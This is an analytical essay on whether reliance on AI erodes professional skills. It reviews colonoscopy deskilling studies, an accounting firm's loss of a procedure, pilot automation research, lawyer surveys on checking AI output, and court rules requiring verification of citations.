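In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly use AI perform colonoscopies without it. The four clinics installed the AI in late 2021, and from then on the date of each examination determined whether it was used. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before and the three months after installation. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after installation, while the doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

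The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the installation and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Adjusted for the patient's age, sex and symptoms and for the examining doctor, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Scimex, called this the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

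This before-and-after comparison was not randomised, because nobody assigned patients to come before or after the AI tool was installed. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore have lowered the rate. The comparison is easy to mistake for a randomised result because the clinics belonged to a randomised trial, but that trial covered only the period after installation, when the date decided which patients got AI.

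Later papers have misreported the result in other ways. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes it as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy. The detection rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a perfect doctor whose patients had no adenomas would have a detection rate of zero. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, places the decline mainly among less experienced doctors, but the study included only experienced ones.

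### Other explanations for the fall

The patients who came after the installation were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences partly cancel out, and adjusting for them hardly changed the result. However, the clinics did not record the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, and the researchers could not adjust for anything the clinics didn't record.

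A bigger change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its national bowel-screening programme. The clinics gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients whose colonoscopies were done with AI, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Yet a pooled analysis of twenty randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. That could explain the gain in those trials, but not why the Polish doctors did no better with AI than they had before it arrived. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both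 be lower even if the doctors had lost no skill.

Margondai and colleagues summarise other criticisms, including the study's lack of withdrawal times, which record how long the doctor spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. A doctor who hurries will miss more, however skilled, so without these times we can't tell whether doctors looked just as carefully but saw less, or spent less time looking.

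Another criticism is that the secondary measures did not fall significantly. This criticism is weak for adenomas per colonoscopy, which dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, also about a fifth, though the figure varies too much between patients to rule out chance (p = 0.071). It is stronger for advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, which doctors found at nearly the same rate before (0.062 per colonoscopy) and after (0.063). Advanced adenomas are usually larger and harder to miss, so patients may have lost less protection than the main result implies. But doctors found only about 90 of them in total, too few to reveal a moderate decline.

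The fall was also uneven. The rates after installation for the second and fourth clinics follow from the paper's other counts.

| Clinic | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate after AI, in colonoscopies without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Clinics 1 and 3 account for most of the decline. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall towards the average by chance. That can explain why rates fell most at the best clinics, but not why they fell in all four.

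The researchers have become more cautious. Budzyń and Romańczyk first said, in an interview carried by The Hospitalist, that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025, replying to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other critics, they and a third author, Yuichi Mori, called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine.

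### Follow-ups in Norway and Japan

Mori also co-wrote the main follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen et al., 2026). Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies across three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, an outcome that requires no laboratory result.

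| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The low end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

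The less experienced doctors seem to have learned something from the AI, but most of their apparent gain comes from a change in who did the colonoscopies. Some of those with low detection rates did very few in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their starting rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

In Poland the doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas doctors in Norway no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once people stop using the tool. This would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill, since a doctor who has stopped searching thoroughly can still recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors accustomed to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopies with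 AI.

The Norwegian result also has a simpler explanation. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, a number given in the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors presumably moved between rooms with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. The Japanese doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same.

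The Japanese study covers one hospital, and its team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide some deskilling. But a loss as rapid as the one in Poland should have shown up early. One study reports a decline and two find none, so the evidence that AI erodes doctors' ability to spot adenomas is weak.

There is even less evidence about beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better-quality colonoscopies, but the study compared only six doctors.

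### An accounting firm that lost a procedure

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, describe a clearer loss of skill at an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. They went there to study automation in general and discovered by accident that experienced accountants could no longer do part of their job. They interviewed 16 people, some several times, between 2016 and 2020.

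The task was managing fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, for the firm's clients. An accountant spreads the cost of each asset over several years, which is called depreciation. In the firm's country, tax and accounting rules often require different depreciation amounts, so someone must track the difference from year to year. Otherwise the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace.

In 2008 the firm bought software that did all this and produced finished tax forms. The software followed fixed rules, unlike a language model, and was very reliable. The tax agency used to query the firm's reports regularly but almost stopped. The accountants gradually stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the agency did ask a question, one accountant pasted in the answer the software suggested.

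The firm had taken some of the precautions that people now recommend for AI. The software could show explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. One employee took outside courses and taught the others, but attendance was voluntary, and one accountant recalled losing interest because the rules were already built into the software. Managers saw no reason to insist because the results were good.

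In 2015 the firm moved to a single accounting system with no special functions for fixed assets. The employee who had attended the courses left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old software had recorded them automatically. "We kind of didn't even know", one accountant said of that step. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to find the errors, and a client asked how it could trust the firm's figures again.

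The accountants rebuilt their knowledge by working backwards from old spreadsheets, studying the tax rules and solving example cases together. The firm made training compulsory and had staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the software had gone, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

The accountants had not all forgotten the same amount. One had worked at the firm for fifteen years and had known the task thoroughly before it was automated. Two others joined around the time the software arrived and never learned the task's finer points. The firm's trouble therefore came from both deskilling and never-skilling, and interviews alone can't separate the two.

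Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on people's memories and did not test anyone's skill before or after. But the missing entries and the consultants' repairs support the accountants' story, and people had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. We can't estimate from one firm how often this happens, but the case shows that qualified staff can lose the knowledge needed to check their own reports, and that they and their managers may not notice while the software works.

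### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to Margondai and colleagues, the pilots' manual flying skills were largely intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more when automation was flying.

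Casner and colleagues tested the pilots at one point in their careers, so the experiment can't measure how quickly these skills faded or prove that the pilots had once been better. Diagnosing a failure may always have been harder for them than steering. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation also weakens manual skill.

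Aviation is unusual in making practice compulsory. To carry passengers, a US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in the type of aircraft being flown or an approved simulator. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Since 2019 airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to fly departures and arrivals by hand on instruments.

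The landing rule mostly maintains the skills that Casner's pilots had kept best. Simulator training is better suited to the skills they found hard, because an instructor can make an instrument fail and see whether the pilot identifies it.

### Which loss resembles legal and audit work

| | Colonoscopy | Accounting | Flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| What got worse | Spotting growths on a screen | Knowing the steps of a procedure and the reasons for them | Reasoning about the situation and about faults |
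| How fast | Within about three months, if the effect is real | At some point during seven years | Unknown |
| Who noticed | Researchers, from clinic records | Clients and the tax agency, months after the software had gone | Researchers, in a simulator |

The speed of the Polish decline is a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss the possibility that the doctors' skills drifted for reasons unrelated to AI, arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same argument, they were unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in that time, especially as they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI.

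Looking for adenomas is more like skimming a draft for anything that seems wrong than doing a full cite check. So even if the Polish result is right, it provides little evidence about whether lawyers will lose the ability to tell what a case decided.

The accounting firm is the closest comparison for auditing a file, and probably for law as well. The accountants failed to notice that an entry was missing from the reports. A lawyer faces the same problem when an AI draft leaves out the decision that defeats its argument. Checking a draft against a difficult opinion also takes something like the pilots' fault-finding, because the lawyer must work out where the draft's reasoning departs from the court's.

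The accountants had forgotten one well-defined procedure, which they could relearn from rules and worked examples. Legal judgment is broader and would presumably take longer to rebuild. However, the firm's accountants almost never had reason to doubt their software, whereas a lawyer whose AI tool invents a case every few weeks is regularly reminded to check.

The firm also discovered the loss of skill only because it changed its software. A law firm that never stops using its AI might not discover a similar loss until an opponent or a judge points out an error.

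### Regular practice without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and that they measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. They argue that doctors who rely on AI may be shifting effort to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel lining, more than losing skill. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. In another of the December letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend sessions without AI for trainees.

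Separate measurement is the more clearly useful half of the proposal. The accounting firm had no warning because it didn't test anyone's knowledge of fixed assets during the seven years.

Practicing without AI may not be enough to maintain performance. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it, far more unaided work than any hospital is likely to schedule as practice. If their skill declined, working without AI nearly half the time did not prevent it. If only their attention slipped, more unaided sessions might not help, because they apparently searched less carefully in the many they already had.

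Feedback may matter more than hours of practice. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so she can repeat the mistake in every unaided examination. The accountants at first learned little from voluntary sessions on rules they didn't have to apply. They recovered through mandatory training in which they solved cases themselves. Pilots in a simulator face a known fault, and an instructor can tell them what they missed. But none of these researchers tested whether regular practice keeps skills from fading.

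An equivalent of the simulator session for lawyers would cost little apart from unbilled time. A firm could give an associate a short brief and the opinions it cites, and ask the associate to identify, without AI, which citations support the argument and which important decision is missing. A senior colleague who knew the answers would then review the results. If the firm repeated the exercise every year with new briefs of similar difficulty, it could also track whether its lawyers were getting worse.

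## Surveys of checking habits and the training of new professionals

Without yearly tests of that kind, most evidence on how lawyers check AI's work comes from asking them. Bar associations and regulators have mostly asked only whether lawyers use AI. According to the State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), 62% of Texas attorneys use it, up from 30% two years earlier, most often for legal research. Of those users, 63% use ChatGPT and 30% use Westlaw's CoCounsel, the most popular product made for lawyers.

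Earlier official figures were much lower. NWSidebar's *Task Force Surveys Washington Legal Professionals on Emerging Technology* (2025) put use in Washington State at 25%, with large differences by firm size. New Law Journal's *Small firms call for tech clarity as AI looms* (2025) describes research by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) in which only 12% of small firms in England and Wales had tried generative AI.

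Commercial surveys report higher AI use. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law firm attorneys use AI at least weekly, and that the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) surveyed more than 700 lawyers. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* surveyed 543 UK legal professionals in mid-2026 and found that 94% used AI, 34% used it daily, and 10% said they now depended on it to do their jobs. LexisNexis sells the research tool Lexis+ AI, and people who answer a technology seller's questions are probably keener on technology than most, so the Texas figure is a safer guide to how common AI use is.

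### How lawyers say they check

The headline results of these surveys don't include how often lawyers open the sources an AI cites. The nearest figure comes from a survey of more than 250 legal professionals by Paragon Legal, a recruitment firm. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (2026) reports that 67% had at some point overridden or corrected AI output. That figure doesn't measure how often they did so, and the other third may have used AI little, checked little or met few errors.

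Many lawyers also distrust AI output. In the LexisNexis surveys, the share of lawyers worried about inaccurate or invented output rose from 57% at the start of 2024 to 83% in mid-2026, while use of AI also grew. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI can reliably verify research. Such worry doesn't guarantee checking, since many of the lawyers in the court records had reasons to check and didn't.

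*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports how four lawyers, none more than five years past qualification, said they review a colleague's output. One compares each sentence of an answer with the relevant part of the contract. Another lists what should be there, such as five exceptions, and confirms that all five are present. A third opens each citation and then searches the rest of the contract for anything the answer left out. These methods are thorough, and the last two can catch omissions. But a lawyer can read a contract to the end, whereas the search for a court decision that a brief should have cited has no such limit.

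In a survey of 380 Indian law students for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 52.6% said they cross-check AI output only "sometimes", although 78.9% had come across a fabricated citation. Most of the students (81.6%) knew that submitting invented cases can be punished as contempt of court. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third knew about the penalty and still checked only sometimes. The survey used a convenience sample, so the exact shares may not hold for Indian law students in general.

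### What senior lawyers think of juniors

The most quoted figures on junior lawyers come from LexisNexis' *The mentorship gap*, a survey of 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland in December 2025 and January 2026. Of those surveyed, 69% worried that new lawyers lack verification and source-checking skills, and 72% were concerned about their legal reasoning. One in-house lawyer said juniors "don't necessarily know how to access primary sources and verify AI output."

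LexisNexis has a commercial interest in the answer, and the same page recommends Lexis+ AI because it links its answers to trusted sources. The page also gives two versions of what the 72% said. In one, they are concerned that juniors who use AI "will struggle" to develop reasoning, and in the other, they have identified an existing skills gap. It first reports that only 2% of lawyers believe AI strengthens their learning, then that only 2% think it *mainly* does so. A lawyer who thinks AI helps in some ways and harms in others could agree that it strengthens learning but not that it mainly does.

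The 69% also combines two complaints, that some juniors can't check work and that others can but don't. Above the Law's *Critical Training In The Age Of GenAI May Require Training The Trainers* (2026) points out that beginners should be able to check a citation, and suggests that the real worry may be that they won't bother. More teaching would help juniors who lack the skill, but those who don't use it need more time or closer supervision.

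ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows* reports on a 2026 Bloomberg Law survey of more than 1,800 students, teachers and lawyers. Of the lawyers, 76% expected new graduates to be able to cite-check AI-generated material, while only 14% expected skill in writing prompts.

Supervisors of junior lawyers may also have gaps in their expertise. In Law360's *AI Set To Transform Junior Lawyer Roles, Survey Finds* (2026), 74% of respondents at law firms named partners as the group least prepared to use AI effectively. A partner who rarely uses AI may still be much better than a junior at judging whether a case supports an argument, but may not know what kinds of mistakes to expect in an AI draft.

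### Confidence in checking over six months

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, asked students and academic staff at a German technical institute about their ability to check AI output, three times over about six months. Participants also worked on four mathematical problems, ranging from a simple percentage to maximising profit under constraints. Over the period, the share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%.

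| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Could check answers to simple problems | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Could check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Could check answers to complex problems | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| Could solve difficult problems alone | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |

The fall from 85.7% to 68.1% amounts to about four people. In the last wave, about 15 of 22 said they could check answers to difficult problems, and about 19 would have if confidence had stayed at its starting level. If the waves are treated as separate groups, the margin of error on the fall is roughly 25 percentage points either way, so chance could explain all of it. Confidence also rose before it fell.

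The participants changed as well. At least 15 of the 36 people in the second wave were new, and at least 13 of those 36 had left by the third. Students, who may be less sure of their maths than staff, made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the last. The study also had no comparison group that went without AI.

Even a reliable fall in confidence would not show that people had become worse at checking. Someone who discovers that AI's mistakes are hard to spot may become less confident but more careful. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test checking ability, and suggest testing it by giving people AI solutions with deliberate errors.

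Confidence can also stay high when performance is poor. On the hardest problem in the last wave, 93.8% thought the AI's solution was correct, but only 47.8% of the submitted answers were correct. The first figure seems to cover only people who had used ChatGPT, so the two are not strictly comparable. Tsim and colleagues cite a study without AI in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with virtual patients. If lawyers judge themselves as badly, their own reports of whether they can still check a brief will be poor evidence of their ability.

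### The junior tasks that taught lawyers to check

The never-skilling argument, which Cline makes for law, depends on which routine tasks taught juniors to check work. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) quotes a description of basic research, cite-checking and first drafts as "once rites of passage for junior attorneys". The table lists the main tasks, the skills lawyers usually say each one teaches, and the use of AI in LexisNexis's mid-2026 survey.

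| Task | What juniors learned from it | UK lawyers using AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Research memo | Finding primary sources and seeing which decisions conflict | 69% |
| Cite check | Opening each source and comparing it with the sentence that cites it | No figure |
| Document review | Reading contracts clause by clause and noticing what is unusual or missing | 53% |
| First draft | Judging the strength of an argument, from a senior colleague's corrections | 53% |

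The middle column rests on lawyers' accounts of their own careers. They learned while doing these tasks, but they also learned from clients, hearings and colleagues, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed. Some lawyers doubt that the tasks taught much. Alessandro Galtieri, a senior in-house lawyer, told LexisNexis that drafting and marking up contracts is "often just drudgery". The case that these tasks teach verification is strongest for the cite check, because it is itself practice at verifying.

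The last column shows that lawyers use AI for these tasks, not that juniors have stopped doing them. Hogan Lovells' *AI in courts demands disciplined legal workflows* suggests that juniors may be the most frequent users of AI because they often handle the first round of research. But in the LexisNexis survey, leaders were more likely than juniors to use AI for both research (73% against 68%) and drafting (62% against 51%). A partner who once sent a research question to a junior can now ask an AI tool instead. The junior then loses the practice without having used AI, and a rule about how juniors use AI would not restore it.

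### Whether junior work is disappearing

If AI were replacing junior work on a large scale, firms would presumably hire fewer juniors. US firms have begun to do so, though not dramatically. FindLaw reports that private practice employed 19,869 graduates of the class of 2025, over 940 (about 4.5%) fewer than the year before. At 141 American and Canadian firms, experienced hires outnumbered new graduates, 3,296 to 3,039. NALP (2026), which tracks law graduates' employment, found that the average office took eight second-year students for the summer of 2025, compared with ten in 2022 and 2023.

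Other figures are more reassuring. According to Above the Law, the class of 2025 had the second-highest employment rate on record, partly because the class was small, and the wider drop in entry-level legal jobs was due in good part to cuts in federal and public interest hiring. NALP's *Employment for the Class of 2025* (2026) notes that similar drops occurred in 2010 and 2015, well before ChatGPT.

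Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tested whether demand for legal work fell fastest in the specialties where AI performs best, as it should have if AI were taking over that work. They found no systematic evidence of this after 2022. Patent and tax work had been declining since before generative AI was widely available. All three work for micro1, which produces tests of legal AI. Their data also cover demand for whole fields of law, so partners could have taken over juniors' tasks without changing the totals.

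Above the Law also cites a report in which most firms planned to favour experienced associates over new graduates through 2027. This can give firms good checkers for a while, because lawyers with several years' experience learned much of their work before AI was common. But a firm that hires only experienced lawyers leaves the cost of training the next group to its competitors.

Doing fewer tasks would not by itself prove that newcomers know less. Bloomberg Law concluded from its survey that AI is "not eroding skills", but lawyers' answers can't establish that, just as LexisNexis's respondents couldn't establish the opposite. Better evidence comes from other fields. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* cites a 2024 study in which students who had practised maths with a standard version of GPT-4 did worse in later exams without AI than those who had never had it. Nobody appears to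 have compared the checking ability of lawyers who trained with and without AI.

### Medical residents

A resident learns diagnosis by seeing many common cases, proposing explanations and finding out which were right. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, argue that AI could interrupt this process early on, so that residents never learn to recognise common patterns of illness. Their article is an opinion piece, and they acknowledge that systematic evidence is limited.

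Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI tools for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, but 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. They also describe a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain the reasoning in it. A supervisor who read only the note would have had no reason to worry. Residents have an advantage over junior lawyers because they still examine patients themselves even when software writes the note.

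### Changes in training, and whether they work

Law schools have mostly added optional training. In the Bloomberg Law survey of students and teachers, two thirds of faculty said their school offered voluntary training on using new technologies in their courses, and 11% said it required professors to take AI training. In the *2026 Law Student Pulse Survey* (2026) by the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells AI research tools, 48% of students faced AI policies that varied by professor. Some teachers, such as Schwarcz in Minnesota, keep AI out of first-year classes. A law school laboratory at Stanford has built a simulator with AI agents modelled on senior lawyers, according to the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence's *Year 2 Report on the Impact of AI* (2025).

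Surveys differ on how common AI training is at law firms. In Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a majority of respondents had received AI training. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports that most firms still lack formal AI policies or training programmes, based on a survey by 8am, which sells software to law firms. Both could be true, since large firms are few but employ many lawyers. Some of the training covers checking AI output. *Prompt, review, repeat*, a guide for trainees from the law firm DWF, begins with a junior who hands in a polished AI research note without opening the sources or mentioning the tool. In LexisNexis's January survey, 52% supported exercises in which juniors check AI output against authoritative sources, but that figure doesn't show how many firms run them.

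The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) issued a warning notice in August 2026 after receiving 42 reports of possible AI misuse in a year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). In the notice, the SRA reminds solicitors of their existing obligations and stresses human oversight.

Medical schools have gone somewhat further. Tsim and colleagues report that Quillen College of Medicine in Tennessee has a five-step process for deciding who gets access to AI, and that Dartmouth's medical school has announced an AI curriculum spanning all four years. In 2025 the Association of American Medical Colleges published seven principles and a policy checklist. El Tarhouny and Farghaly suggest adding practice sessions without digital aids and assessing how trainees reason, not only what they produce.

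None of these accounts reports whether trainees catch more AI errors afterwards. The only result Tsim and colleagues mention for the programmes is that an earlier pilot showed Dartmouth's plan was feasible. They also cite a 2023 trial of a related exercise, in which 80 teams of students treated simulated patients and rated their own confidence. Discussing the case as a team narrowed but did not close the gap between confidence and accuracy.

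A law school could evaluate verification exercises without denying them to any student. It could give the exercises to a randomly chosen half of the class in the autumn and to the rest in the spring, and test how well all the students catch planted errors between the two rounds.

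## Source-checking duties, sanctions and disclosure rules

Law schools may take years to find out whether their training works. In the meantime, courts have tried to make people check AI-generated filings through three kinds of requirements. A duty to check requires lawyers to confirm each source, a certification requirement makes filers sign a statement that someone has done so, and a disclosure rule makes them tell the court that they used AI. Disclosing AI use doesn't satisfy the duty to check, and a lawyer who reads every case can still break the disclosure rule by forgetting the AI form.

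### The wording of the rules

In June 2025, the English High Court held in *Ayinde v Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for legal research must "check the accuracy of such research by reference to authoritative sources" before they rely on it. A barrister had cited five cases that did not exist, and in a second case a solicitor had relied on research that his own client did with AI. The duty also covers AI research done by someone else, so the solicitor could not blame his client.

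American lawyers follow their state's professional rules, which most states base on models written by the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, interprets those models. LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) reports that the opinion tells lawyers never to rely on AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. The opinion suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has found it reliable before. I think that advice has aged badly. The Sixth Circuit has since dealt with false quotations that a lawyer took from Westlaw's CoCounsel, and a run of good results tempts people to stop checking.

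The Florida Supreme Court (2026), in case No. SC2026-0673, amended the state's rule on signatures, effective 15 June 2026. Anyone who signs a filing, whether or not they are a lawyer, now certifies that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Penalties for a false certification range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

Under the Florida rule, signers represent that there are good grounds for the document only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause about authorities has no such qualification. Read literally, the clause means that a lawyer who checks carefully but misses one fake case has made a false representation, although the judge may decide not to punish it. The phrase "accurately cited" is less clear. A wrong page number obviously violates it, but a lawyer could argue that citing a real case for something it does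 not hold doesn't.

Texas addressed that gap in a draft rule published in June 2026, which the state's Supreme Court expected to take effect on 1 October. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that they "verified its accuracy", including that the citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A comment adds that the rule is not meant to govern disputes over interpreting existing authorities. The rule might or might not cover the *Perconti* citation in *Leiske v. Kidd*, because *Perconti* does not contain the point it was cited for, but the lawyer insisted that it supported him.

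The order in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.* (Will, 2025) combines disclosure with certification. An, who was representing himself in Delaware's Court of Chancery, filed a motion that attributed quotations and legal points to real decisions that do not contain them. Vice Chancellor Lori Will, who later sanctioned Richard Rollo in *Leiske*, searched Westlaw for one of the quotations and found it only in An's motion. She wrote that using AI in legal work is "not inherently problematic". She permanently denied the motion because An had insisted that his citations were on point, but she did not fine him.

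Will's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025) requires An to swear that he used generative AI whenever he prepares a later filing with it. He must also name the tool and identify the pages, paragraphs or sections it created. Finally, he must confirm that a person has reviewed that text, that every citation is accurate, and that "the authority stands for the cited proposition". That last requirement covers misrepresented authority. The order binds only An, but other Delaware judges have issued similar orders, including one by Wright (2025) with the same title.

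*Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025), issued by a federal judge in Colorado, requires every filing before her to include a certificate about the "use, or non-use" of generative AI, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. If AI drafted any of the text, they must certify that a person reviewed it for accuracy and that the citations refer to real authorities. An attorney could evade an order that requires disclosure only when AI is used by leaving out the form. Hiding AI use from Wang requires lying in writing, which is riskier.

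### California, Canada and Australia

California may add a duty to check citations to its rule on candour, which already forbids lawyers from knowingly misquoting authority to a court. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add an official comment saying that lawyers must ensure no authority they cite is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". This wording is broader than Florida's because it also covers genuine quotations that had a different meaning in the original. A second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026.

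The State Bar of California first proposed that lawyers verify all AI output, as described in LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The State Bar's revised text, *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment over all their AI use but to verify only the authorities they cite. The change is sensible, because a lawyer who asks AI for twenty possible arguments and discards nineteen has no reason to verify the nineteen.

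Midpage, a legal research company, supports the candour comment but objects that it singles out citations produced with AI, which might lead lawyers to infer that other citations carry a lesser duty. The Texas court avoided this by stating in its own comment that accuracy matters whether or not anyone used AI.

California's legislature has also voted for a law restricting lawyers' use of generative AI, World IP Review reports. The law firm Holland & Knight counts the state among the first to do this, according to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). Rhode Island's Supreme Court amended its rules in June 2026, according to *Rhode Island Supreme Court Lays Out GenAI Guidelines* (Perez, 2026). In October, the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put verification and disclosure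 under separate guidelines.

Canadian courts have tried disclosure and certification separately. Since December 2023, the Federal Court has required a declaration in any document that contains AI-generated content. It clarified in May 2024 that parties don't have to declare AI that only suggested changes for a person to make, and that a declaration will not by itself count against a party. Ontario's civil rules don't require disclosure of AI use, but since December 2024 they have required written arguments to include a signed statement that the signer is "satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority" cited. This covers invented cases, but a lawyer could truthfully sign the statement for a brief that misrepresents real ones.

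Under a practice note in force since February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, bars witnesses from using generative AI to write affidavits and requires them to state that they have not done so. Lawyers may use it for written arguments, but must then verify in the document that the authorities they cite exist, are accurate and are relevant. They may not rely solely on another generative AI tool for this check.

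### Two courts on what checking means

These rules require lawyers to check their sources but say little about what a proper check involves, and American appeal courts have given different answers. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, the Seventh Circuit considered a brief in an immigration case that cited two nonexistent cases and a made-up quotation. The lawyer denied using AI and said she was "way too technologically challenged" to try. She presumed she had copied the passage from an older brief, which she could no longer find. The court found this plausible, partly because the false citations mostly supported a point that nobody disputed, and it admonished her without a fine. It reminded lawyers that checking is "easier now than ever", since they can submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis.

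Three weeks later, the Oregon Court of Appeals took a much less favourable view of cite checking. The brief in *Williams v. Honl* cited nine cases and attributed to six of them quotations or legal points they did not contain. The lawyer admitted that she had researched and drafted with AI and had not compared the results with the cases. Lagesen (2026) wrote that generating a brief with AI and then simply cite-checking it "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law". In her view, cite checking does not require a law degree. She made an argument about both deskilling and never-skilling, that lawyers acquire and keep their knowledge by reading, writing and talking about the law, and that those who use AI instead risk "losing claim to the title of lawyer".

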